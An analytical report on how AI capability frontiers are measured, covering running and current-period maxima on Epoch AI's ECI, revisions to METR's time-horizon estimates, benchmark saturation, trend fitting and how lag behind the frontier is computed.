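Developers have a model before they release it, so the best model in existence is usually ahead of the best public one. For example, Mercor tested Fable 5 before its launch on 9 June, when the public record on the ECI was still GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71. Fable 5 later scored 162.48, so the public record understated what AI could already do by at least 0.77 points. The gap may have been larger, since Anthropic or another company may have had a stronger model at the time.

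The size of this gap depends on how long developers hold models back. Epoch estimates that the ECI record among reasoning models has risen 14 points per year. At that pace, a public tracker would be about 3.5 points behind if developers release their best models three months after finishing them, and 7 points behind if they wait six. These figures are illustrations, because internal progress may not follow the public trend.

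When the public record is flat, we therefore can't tell from scores alone whether developers have stopped improving their models or only stopped releasing the improved ones. Some outsiders may know more, because Anthropic has promised selected government agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. During that early access, the highest score among the models available to those agencies would be higher than the public maximum.

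### Regulation and "apparent" regress

In an economics study of French poultry processors, Bontemps and colleagues use the term "apparent" technical regress for a frontier that moves backward because of new rules. They describe any observed movement of the frontier as the sum of technical progress, which pushes it outward, and stricter regulation, which can push it inward. If the effect of regulation is larger, the industry seems to lose technology even though firms still know everything they knew before.

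In the 2012 conference version of the study, the frontier moved outward by 16% from 1996 to 2000, then inward by 13% from 2000 to 2006. Firms stayed almost the same distance from the frontier during the second period, so the decline didn't come from ordinary firms falling behind the best ones. One likely cause was a ban in November 2000 on feeding meat and bone meal to animals. Processors had sold their slaughter waste for this purpose, but after the ban they had to pay someone to take it away.

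The APEX-SWE results can be split in the same way. The best available score was 45.3% before Fable 5's release. Fable 5 raised it by 20.2 percentage points but scored 10.7 points lower after its return, leaving a net gain of 9.5 points. A chart that compared only early June with July would show moderate progress but not the larger rise and fall in between.

The cause is easier to identify for Fable 5 than for the poultry industry, because the dates of the order and the new classifier are known and Mercor tested the model before and after. Bontemps and colleagues had to infer the effect of regulation from its timing, and several rules changed over those years.

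APEX-SWE counts completed programming tasks and gives no credit for blocking cyberattacks, so safeguards that block them can only lower a service's score or leave it unchanged.

Whether the classifier made Fable 5 much safer is disputed. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. But it also found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. If so, blocking the technique only in Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could use other models. Anthropic opposed the order, so it had an interest in playing down the danger.

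## What happens to the frontier when scores or benchmarks are revised?

A running maximum can't fall within one version of the data, but a revision can lower its value for a past date. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours, the highest it had published. Eleven days later, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered both the model's estimate and the record for 20 February to about 12 hours.

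Changes to release dates or to the list of models can have the same effect, and a revision can also raise a past record.

### The correction of March 2026

Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gives the original estimate of about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to nearly 98 hours. METR later corrected the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes, about 17% lower. The newsletter Understanding AI gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which probably reflects the corrected calculation.

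The mistake was in how METR fitted its curves of success rate against task length. METR was supposed to choose the curve that made each model's results most likely, but its software also penalized steep curves. Most of the tasks are shorter than the horizon of a strong model such as Opus 4.6. A flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so METR overestimated the horizon. For weak models, the penalty tended to make the estimate too short.

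### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

A larger revision came in January 2026, when METR replaced its original measurements, Time Horizon 1.0, with version 1.1. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and changed the description or human completion time of 53 others, so only 102 tasks are the same in both versions. METR also switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

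| Model | Horizon in 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

In version 1.0 of METR's time horizon estimates, the November 2023 GPT-4 had a horizon more than 50% longer than the March one. In version 1.1, the two are nearly equal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) offers a possible reason for this instability. Among METR's 228 tasks, those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than those that take 2 minutes. A small change in a model's estimated ability can therefore change its horizon greatly within that range.

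The trend became steeper because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The online post *METR Time Horizons* called the faster estimate of progress the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI. But both estimates used the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

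The new software's effect on any one model's change is hard to isolate. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, so the switch seems to have lowered it by 17%. But on the new tasks, it was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect. METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

The revision made the estimates more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. Long tasks matter most for such models, but METR has still timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and has estimated the times for the rest.

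### Why ECI scores move without a new test

The ECI changes more often than METR's suite. Epoch AI acknowledges that refitting the index with new results can shift a model's score even if nobody has retested the model.

Suppose a model gets 60% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. The ECI's equation gives it a capability of about 154. If results from other models then lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty to 149, the same 60% gives a capability of about 153. In practice the effect is smaller, because a model's ECI score is estimated from several benchmarks.

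The scale itself can also move, because it is defined by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If GPT-5 does better than expected on a new benchmark, its score stays at 150 and other models' scores adjust. For example, a model at 154 is 1.2 times as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as GPT-5 is. If the estimated distance between the two fixed models grows by 5% and nothing else changes, that model's score drops to 152.9.

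An earlier Epoch AI dataset, which covers models up to December 2025, shows how large such shifts can be.

| Model | Release date | Earlier dataset | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 150.00 | fixed |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 150.25 | 149.63 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
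| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |

These shifts may not come from refitting alone, since Epoch may have added results for these models in the meantime. The earlier dataset also includes models from before 2023, though Epoch found that adding them hardly affected the rankings. All the shifts are well within the 90% intervals, but they can still be larger than the 0.89-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, so a later revision could easily reverse the order of those two.

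Some pairs of models switched order. GPT-5.2 was 1.96 points below the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro in the earlier dataset and 0.25 above it in September. GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction, from just above GPT-5 to just below it. Whether either model counts as a regression therefore depends on which dataset the reader uses. The intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 narrowed by about half, so the later figures are more precise for at least those two models.

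### How revisions change the list of records

From GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, the two datasets each contain 13 record-setting models and differ on only one, from mid-2024. The earlier dataset has a single entry for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated 24 May 2024, with a score of 132.32. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 when it came out in June, so it did not set a record. Epoch AI's September table has two entries for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with scores of 127.17 for the May version and 132.69 for the September version. The earlier dataset's single entry probably combined the May release date with results from the later version.

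Separating the two versions makes Claude 3.5 Sonnet a record-setting model, although its score is 130 by definition in both datasets. The running maximum for the end of June 2024 falls from 132.32 to 130, a larger revision than Gemini 3 Pro's.

Corrected dates and late additions also affect the current-period maximum. The earlier dataset dates the first Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April 2025 instead of 31 March, which moves it from the first quarter to the second. This produces a 0.65-point decline in the first quarter that does not appear in the September table.

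The earlier dataset also lacks GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025. In that dataset, the best model released in November scored 153.99 and the best released in December scored 152.88, so the monthly series fell. In the September table, which includes GPT-5.2 Pro, the series rises from 153.06 to 155.07 over the same two months. Adding a model late can therefore change a current-period figure months after the period has ended.

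### How mixing versions creates false regressions

A tracker that keeps old scores after changing its test can make a better model look worse. GPT-4o had a longer time horizon than the November 2023 GPT-4 on both versions of METR's test. But comparing GPT-4's score from version 1.0 with GPT-4o's from version 1.1 would show a fall of about 40%.

| Source of the scores | GPT-4 (November 2023) | GPT-4o |
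|---|---|---|
| Both from version 1.0 | 8.5 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| Both from version 1.1 | 3.6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4 from 1.0, GPT-4o from 1.1 | 8.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Mixing versions has the opposite effect for stronger models. In version 1.0, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a longer horizon than GPT-5, at 173 minutes compared with 138. When METR published version 1.1 on 29 January, it had retested GPT-5 but not Codex-Max. Comparing GPT-5's new horizon of 214 minutes with Codex-Max's old 173 would have made the newer model look worse than the older one. METR added Codex-Max to the new version five days later, and its page shows the two versions in separate charts.

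A false record on a time horizon chart doesn't last long, because horizons have no upper limit and have been growing quickly, but one on a test scored from 0 to 100% could last for years. If the best score on an easy version was 95% and today's best model gets 60% on a harder replacement, a running maximum that combines both versions would stay at 95% even if new models improved from 60% to 90%. A combined current-period maximum would fall 35 points in the quarter of the switch.

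Sometimes a tracker has to keep older results because nobody can replace them. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0, in part because some were no longer available. For its trend since 2019, which it labeled "stitched", it used version 1.0 figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and version 1.1 figures for later models. The doubling time was about 196 days with either method.

### Linking two versions through shared models

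If enough models have taken both versions of a test, a tracker can estimate how scores on one correspond to scores on the other. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, did this for seven models that METR had measured on both versions, by fitting

log(new horizon) = a + b × log(old horizon)

If b is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. Costa estimated b at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. The interval excludes 1, so no single factor converts the old scores well. At the estimated value, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version would have about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one.

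The same calculation on METR's January figures for the seven models in the first table gives a b of about 1.26. Costa's estimate may be lower because of METR's March correction, which shortened strong models' horizons and lengthened weak models' horizons. On the line fitted to the January figures, the old and new versions give the same horizon at about an hour. Shorter horizons tend to shrink on the new version, and longer ones tend to grow.

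This line would convert Codex-Max's old 173 minutes to about 230, just above GPT-5's 214. That removes the false regression, but the seven models typically fall about 30% above or below the line, so determining whether Codex-Max or GPT-5 is better still requires testing both on the same version.

Seven models are also too few to describe the link precisely. Costa calculates that a sample this size has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from b = 1 only if the departure is about 25% or more. To detect a 10% departure, METR would need about 31 shared models, assuming the noise and the spread of scores stay the same. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which had six models in common, would need about 23.

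A further problem with the MMLU comparison is that its result depends on the scale. Using raw percentages, Costa found a slope of 1.312, which suggests that gaps between models widen on MMLU-Pro. With log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0 and 100%, the slope was 0.976, which suggests that all models shift by about the same amount. Six models are too few to determine which is right, and MMLU-Pro also changed the questions and the number of answer choices.

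Costa recommends choosing the shared models in advance, from different model families and across the whole range of scores. METR's seven shared models fall well short of that, since none has an old horizon between 8.5 and 56 minutes. Several open-weight models could fill the gap, including DeepSeek-V3 (18 minutes), DeepSeek-R1 (27), gpt-oss-120b (42) and Kimi K2 Thinking (54), based on the version 1.0 results that Epoch AI lists. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so testers could rerun them on each future version of the benchmark.

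Some revisions would be easier to convert. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the human times behind METR's tasks. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. This is close to the simple case in which b is 1.

### Faulty questions in FrontierMath

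FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult math problems, underwent a different kind of revision. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version had an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% in Tier 4, the hardest. If models can't get credit on faulty problems, even a perfect model would score only 57% on Tiers 1 to 3.

For the ECI, Epoch therefore rescales the old results so that the highest possible score counts as 1:

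adjusted score = raw score / (1 − error rate)

The adjustment turns a raw score of 40% on Tiers 1 to 3 into 70%. Without it, a model close to the real maximum of 57% would appear to have almost half the problems left to solve, and a chart of scores would level off at 57% however much models improved.

Joining raw scores from the two versions would show progress that didn't happen. A model that solves half of the error-free problems would score 28.5% on the old lower tiers and about 50% on a corrected version of similar difficulty.

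When a model has results on both versions, only its result on the second enters the index. This avoids counting nearly the same test twice, but it also means that no model in the index has scores on both versions. Their relative difficulty has to be estimated from models' results on other benchmarks. METR's time horizons are among those benchmarks, so a revision by METR can also change ECI scores.

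### When a model reaches the top of the test

A flat or falling line can also mean that a test has run out of difficult tasks. To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model usually completes and others that it usually fails. No task in version 1.1 takes a person more than 30 hours, and few come close. In February, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

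As a rough calculation, suppose one model has a true horizon of 40 hours and another 80, and each model's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the task's length. On a 16-hour task, the first succeeds 71% of the time and the second 83%. If all 31 of METR's long tasks took 16 hours, the second would complete only about four more on average, so a few unlucky runs or faulty tasks could make it score lower than the first.

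Near the ceiling, succeeding on more tasks can lower a model's score. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve. Without very long tasks to pull it down, the flatter curve fell to 50% only at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. A newer model that makes fewer careless mistakes could therefore have a lower 50% horizon than an older one despite being more reliable.

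A few tasks can matter just as much. Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. The drop was mainly due to excluding the model's high scores on a few machine learning research tasks. METR believes those scores were legitimate. For most other models, the change was within 10%.

METR has since raised the ceiling. It published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including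 GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. At 40 hours, that is two and a half times the old ceiling.

The full title of METR's post adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". In one of the new open-ended tasks, models had to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. If METR combined such tasks with the coding tasks in a single horizon, models could score lower than before without having become worse. The new horizons also can't simply continue the old line. A model that reached the 16-hour limit in version 1.1 has to take a new test before anyone can say whether a later model has beaten it.

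## How does the choice of measure change the reported pace of progress?

Four reasonable ways of fitting a line to the same ECI scores give between 12.3 and 13.6 points of progress a year since early 2023. Epoch AI's headline figure of 14 points a year covers only reasoning models and a shorter period, starting in September 2024. The figures differ because the fits include different models and weight the year in which no model beat GPT-4 differently.

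Epoch AI explains that the ECI's scale is arbitrary, so only relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress. A rise from 6 to 12 points a year would mean that progress had become twice as fast.

### Four ways to fit a line

Each slope below comes from an ordinary least-squares fit, which picks the line that minimizes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The scores are from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, with reasoning and non-reasoning models pooled.

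| Points in the fit | What the slope estimates | Effect of a model below the record | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 record-setting models, at their release dates | How fast scores rise from record to record | None | 13.6 |
| The running maximum, once a quarter | How fast the best score so far rises, including the waits | None, but a quarter without a record adds a flat point | 12.3 |
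| The best new model of each quarter | How fast the best new releases improve | Counts if it is the quarter's best | 13.4 |
| The 90th percentile of each quarter's new models | How fast strong releases in general improve | Counts through its rank | 13.4 |

The first two fits use the same records but weight them differently. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days. That period is one point in the first fit and four points at 126.19 in the second, where the extra points raise the left end of the line and make it flatter. Fitting only record-setting models gives more weight to times when records come quickly.

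The 90th percentile is the lowest score with at least 90% of a quarter's models at or below it. It depends less on one exceptional model than the highest score does, but more on how many weaker models the tracker includes. In the third quarter of 2026 it rose from 158.67 to 161.06, even though the best new model scored lower than the previous quarter's. Most of that rise came from having fewer models. The 90th percentile was the third-highest of 24 scores in the second quarter and the second-highest of 17 in the third. Between those quarters, the third-highest score rose by only 0.19 points, and the second-highest fell by 0.65.

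### Why the series that falls shows faster growth

The trend line for the current-period maximum is steeper than the one for the running maximum, at 13.4 points a year against 12.3, even though the current-period maximum declined in four quarters and the running maximum in none. This is because most of those declines came early. A low score near the start of a series pulls down the left end of the line and makes it steeper, while a low score near the end makes it flatter.

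The difference between the two slopes depends only on the gap to record, g(t), in each quarter:

slope of C − slope of R = −Σ (t − t̄) g(t) / Σ (t − t̄)²

Here t̄ is the middle of the series, the fourth quarter of 2024. A gap before t̄ raises the slope of C relative to that of R, and a gap after t̄ lowers it. The effect grows with distance from t̄. The three gaps in 2023 add 1.18 points a year to the slope of C, and the small gap in 2026 subtracts 0.09.

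The faster growth is therefore mostly a recovery from the 2023 dip. If the fit starts in January 2024, the order reverses, and the running maximum rises 14.8 points a year compared with 14.6 for the current-period maximum. Changing the questionable date for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo from January 2024 to November 2023 lowers the full-period slope of C from 13.4 to 13.0.

### Epoch AI's two trends

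Epoch AI fits one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5, and another to 10 non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The reasoning line rises by 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning line. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

Around each line is a 90% prediction band for the next record-setting model. Epoch AI builds it from its 500 bootstrap samples of the index. It fits a line to the frontier in each sample, then combines the 500 results:

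F(x | t) = (1/500) × Σ F_ν((x − a − b t) / s)

F(x | t) is the probability that a record-setting model released at time t scores at most x. Each sample d has its own intercept a, slope b and typical scatter s around the line. F_ν is the Student t distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails when the line is fitted to few models. The band runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined distribution, so it includes both uncertainty about the line and the scatter of models around it. In June 2026 the band was about eight points wide.

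The 6-point figure doesn't measure how fast the overall frontier moved before reasoning models. Five of the ten non-reasoning models came out after o1-mini and scored below it or a later reasoning model, so they never held the overall record. The other five, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, give a slope of only 2.3 points a year. That slope is weak evidence, because GPT-4's 90% interval is more than nine points wide.

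In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI pooled both kinds of model and fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to November 2025, choosing the breakpoint that best fit the data. The trend rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that. The first slope is higher than 6 partly because the data include models from before GPT-4, when the record climbed from 104 to about 119 within a few months.

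Two lines fit better than one, and measures that penalize their extra flexibility still favored them in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets. The date of the change is much less certain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. That whole interval is before the release of o1-mini, the first reasoning model in the data. This may be because two lines that must meet can't reproduce a sudden jump, so the best fit bends earlier.

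Both analyses include only models that set a record, which can hide differences between developers. OpenAI made 10 of the 13 reasoning models in the current fit. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short online posts, nostalgebraist argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

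The September table gives some support for the later change. Anthropic's best score rose by 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, then by 23.2 points a year up to Fable 5. But the second rate depends heavily on Fable 5, and falls to 15.3 if the period ends twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8.

The reported pace also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in both fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

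### What a run of weaker models does to the slope

Epoch AI's fit excludes models that score below the record, so they can't lower its slope. The slope stayed at 14.2 points a year, to one decimal place, through the twenty models released after Fable 5. It changes only when a model sets a new record, and it falls if that record comes late enough or is a small enough improvement.

Suppose that no model had beaten Fable 5 for six months and then, on 9 December 2026, one had scored 163. The slope would have stayed at 14.2 for the whole six months, then dropped to 12.7 on the day the new record was set.

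A fit to the quarterly running maximum responds sooner, because each quarter without a new record adds a point at the previous record's level. One more flat quarter at the end of 2026 would have lowered the fit's slope from 12.3 to 12.0. The current-period maximum reflects both the size and length of a decline, but it is also affected by noise and the timing of releases.

### How to read a plateau

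Even when the running maximum is flat, it shows how long the current record has stood. On 1 September 2026, Fable 5's record was 84 days old, which was longer than usual but not exceptional. The 16 waits for a new record between Claude 3 Opus and Fable 5 had a median of 48 days. Three lasted at least 84 days, and the longest was the 104 days between o1 and the first Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Comparing the record with the trend also takes into account how fast scores were expected to rise. Fable 5 was half a point above Epoch AI's central line when it came out. By 27 August the line had reached 165.02, 2.54 points above the record of 162.48. The lower edge of the band was then 161.74, still below the record, but it would have passed the record in the week before 17 September, when it stood at 162.49.

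Leaving the band would not have proved that progress had slowed, because the band is a prediction for the next record-setting model, not for the record on a given day. From mid-September, a model that barely beat Fable 5 would have fallen in the lowest 5% of the predictions. That would have been a reason to doubt the trend, though a later model could still have returned to it.

The same check can fail to detect a long plateau if the plateau helped determine the trend. In late February 2024, just before Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4's record, the trend line for non-reasoning models was at 129.10 and the lower edge of its band was at 123.49. GPT-4's score of 126.19, still the record after almost a year, was well inside the band. But Epoch AI fitted that line later, to data that include the plateau, and a fair test would need a trend fitted before the plateau began.

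The 2026 plateau ended before the record could leave the band. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its new flagship model, was online by 3 September. These are the ECI scores for the leading models of the autumn, rounded as published:

| Model | ECI | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July, for comparison) | 162 | Lee |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | Lee |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | Lee |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | Globaia |

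These scores come from later versions of the index. Sol scored 161.06 in September, and Astra leads it by about 4 points, so Astra would score roughly 165 on the September scale. That is 2.5 points above Fable 5 and almost exactly on the trend line, which was at 165.29 on 3 September. Adding a model with that score and date to the fit would lower the slope only from 14.2 to 14.1. In hindsight, the plateau was an ordinary wait before a larger increase in score.

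By November the question had changed to whether progress was faster than the trend. On 12 November the extended trend line was at 168.01 and the upper edge of its band was at 174.05, so Fable 5.2's score of 174 was near the top of the band. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were by then the two highest-scoring models on the index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

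A plateau may end on one measure and continue on another. Lee reports that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, below Fable 5.1's 167. So a running maximum of software engineering scores would not have risen with Astra's release.

On a single benchmark, a flat line may also mean that scores are already near the maximum. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so later models can hardly raise those records. Fitting a curve that levels off can help identify this, but such curves often rest on few points. Krakauer fitted curves with four adjustable values to 7 to 10 records per benchmark. For HumanEval, a coding test, the best-fitting curve levels off at 104%, an impossible score. For two mathematics tests, a straight line fitted best, although it must eventually pass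 100%.

### Lag in months

Readers often want to know how many months a model is behind, not how many points. For a model that does not set a record, the lag is

lag = the model's release date − the first date on which the running maximum reached its score

Claude Opus 5 scored 161.59 on 24 July 2026. The running maximum first passed that level on 23 April, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, so Opus 5 was three months behind.

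The lag doesn't depend on the ECI's arbitrary scale. Stretching some parts of the scale and compressing others would change every slope but not the lag, as long as the models kept their order. But the lag is sensitive to small differences in score, because the record moves in steps. If GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 0.13 points lower, Fable 5 would have been the first model to pass Opus 5's level, and the lag would have halved to 45 days. Record scores also tend to be too high, so lags measured against them tend to be too long.

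Two other methods turn a score into a lag. One finds the date when the trend line, rather than the actual record, reached the model's score. The other divides the model's gap to the record by the slope of the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses similar reasoning on its original scale, where the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Its ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, so Ho and colleagues conclude that several leading developers were probably only a few months apart.

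| Model | ECI | Months since the record reached its score | Months since the trend reached its score | Gap to record divided by slope, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (24 July) | 161.59 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 (16 July) | 157.33 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.6 (12 August) | 156.15 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

In relative terms, the three methods differ most for Opus 5 because its score is close to the record. The first figure is large because GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points ahead of the trend when it came out, so the record reached Opus 5's level early. The last figure is small because the record had barely risen since April. That figure excludes time when the record stood still, so it can make a model look nearly up to date during a plateau.

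If a series can fall, it may give more than one value for a model's lag behind the frontier. Llama 3-70B scored 122.56 on 18 April 2024. The running maximum had passed that level only once, with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, which gives a lag of 401 days, or about 13 months. The quarterly current-period maximum was above 122.56 in the first quarter of 2023, below it for the rest of that year, and above it again in the first quarter of 2024. On that series, the lag is about a year from the first crossing or about a quarter from the most recent one.

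The first answer is the time since a model first reached that score, and the second is the time since new releases returned to it. A running maximum avoids the ambiguity because it can cross each level only once.

### Quantile frontiers and a test across time

Scores can also rise because developers spend more on training. To separate this from other kinds of progress, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) plots scores against computing power instead of time. It uses about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly tested ones to estimate the score a developer can reach with a given amount of pre-training computation.

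They did not use the highest score, because outliers were common. For each benchmark they estimated the 0.98 quantile, a curve that about 98% of models should fall on or below:

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

Here z is the logarithm of the computation used in pre-training, y₀ is the lowest level of the curve, L is its height, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalizes a model above the curve by 0.98 times its distance from the curve and a model below by 0.02 times its distance, apart from some smoothing near the curve. One model above the curve therefore balances 49 models the same distance below it. A weak new model has very little influence on the curve, whereas in a fit to records it would have none.

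A model pre-trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations can reach an estimated 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on a set of hard math problems. A newer model that used less pre-training computation than an older one may score lower and still match the estimate for the amount it used.

To test whether the curves hold for later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curves to one period's models and checked what share of the next period's models fell on or below them. On four of six benchmarks, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the math problems, more new models than expected beat the old curve, so the score attainable with a given amount of computation was rising.

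This test is much better at detecting progress than decline. If every new model scored far below the old curve, the share below it would be 100%, only 2 points above the target, and the result would still count as stable by that standard. To detect declines, a tracker should fit a new curve to each period and compare it with the old one at the same amount of computation.

The fitted curve also can't fall as computation increases, because the method requires β to be zero or more. The running maximum has a similar restriction, but Zhang and colleagues checked theirs against the data. Among models that had only been pre-trained, those with more computation often scored lower than those with less. After further training, the highest attainable scores rose with computation much more consistently.

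The method would be difficult to apply to the ECI's leading models because it requires knowing how much computation each one used. Even for GPT-4, Epoch AI gives only a rough estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold range.

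## How should a capability series be chosen and presented?

The running maximum shows what AI has been able to do, and the current-period maximum shows how good recent releases are. One chart can include both if it also plots every model as a point. People choosing a model need the available-model maximum, which requires the dates when each group of users gained and lost access to each model.

### Matching the measure to the question

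People who prepare for AI misuse need the running maximum, the highest test score any model has reached so far, because a weaker release doesn't remove the stronger model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the running maximum in its trends report.

The main objection to a running maximum is that it preserves mistakes. If a record came from luck or a faulty task, no later test of another model can bring the line down. However, testers can recheck the record-holder, which is much less work than retesting every model, and correct the line if the score was wrong. When the purpose is to prepare safeguards, an overestimate is also usually less dangerous than an underestimate, though it can lead to needless restrictions. AISI warns that it may instead underestimate what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them and doesn't give them as much computation as they could use.

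To compare this quarter's new models with last quarter's, a reader needs the current-period maximum, because a running maximum can never fall. But the current-period maximum also depends on which companies released models. August 2026 is an extreme case. In Epoch AI's September table, the best new score fell from 161.59 in July to 157.12 in August, the lowest monthly figure since February, even though all five models released in August scored higher than anything their developers had released before.

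| August 2026 release | ECI | Developer's previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 157.12 | 154.61 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 156.42 | 153.55 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 156.15 | 153.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (DeepSeek) | 155.18 | 154.35 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 155.16 | 154.33 |

The monthly maximum fell because the table has no August release from Anthropic or OpenAI. A longer period reduces this problem, since the leading developers are more likely to release something in a quarter than in a month. Publishing the number of new models in each period and a separate line for each developer also helps. The current-period maximum can still be useful, but it describes the models released in that period rather than the state of the technology.

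Users and buyers need the available-model maximum. Gringras and Salahshoor used a version of it to judge academic papers, which is fair to the researchers because they couldn't have tested a model they had no access to. Many buyers can't afford the model with the highest score, but a price limit solves that problem. Most buyers also don't need the highest score, and their work may not resemble the tests in the index, so they can treat the top few models as a shortlist and try them on real work.

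A publisher with room for only one line should draw the running maximum and plot every model's score as a point on the same chart. Readers can use the points to find the best new model of any period, but they can't see from the line alone how models that scored below an earlier best performed.

### What the chart should show

The running maximum should be drawn as a step line. A straight line between records would show scores that no model had achieved. For example, o1 set a record of 142.67 in December 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it to 144.63 at the end of March. A straight line would put the record at about 143.65 in early February, when it was still 142.67.

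The current-period maximum works better as a short horizontal bar for each period. If the bars aren't joined, a period without releases is blank, and readers are less likely to mistake the series for a second version of the record.

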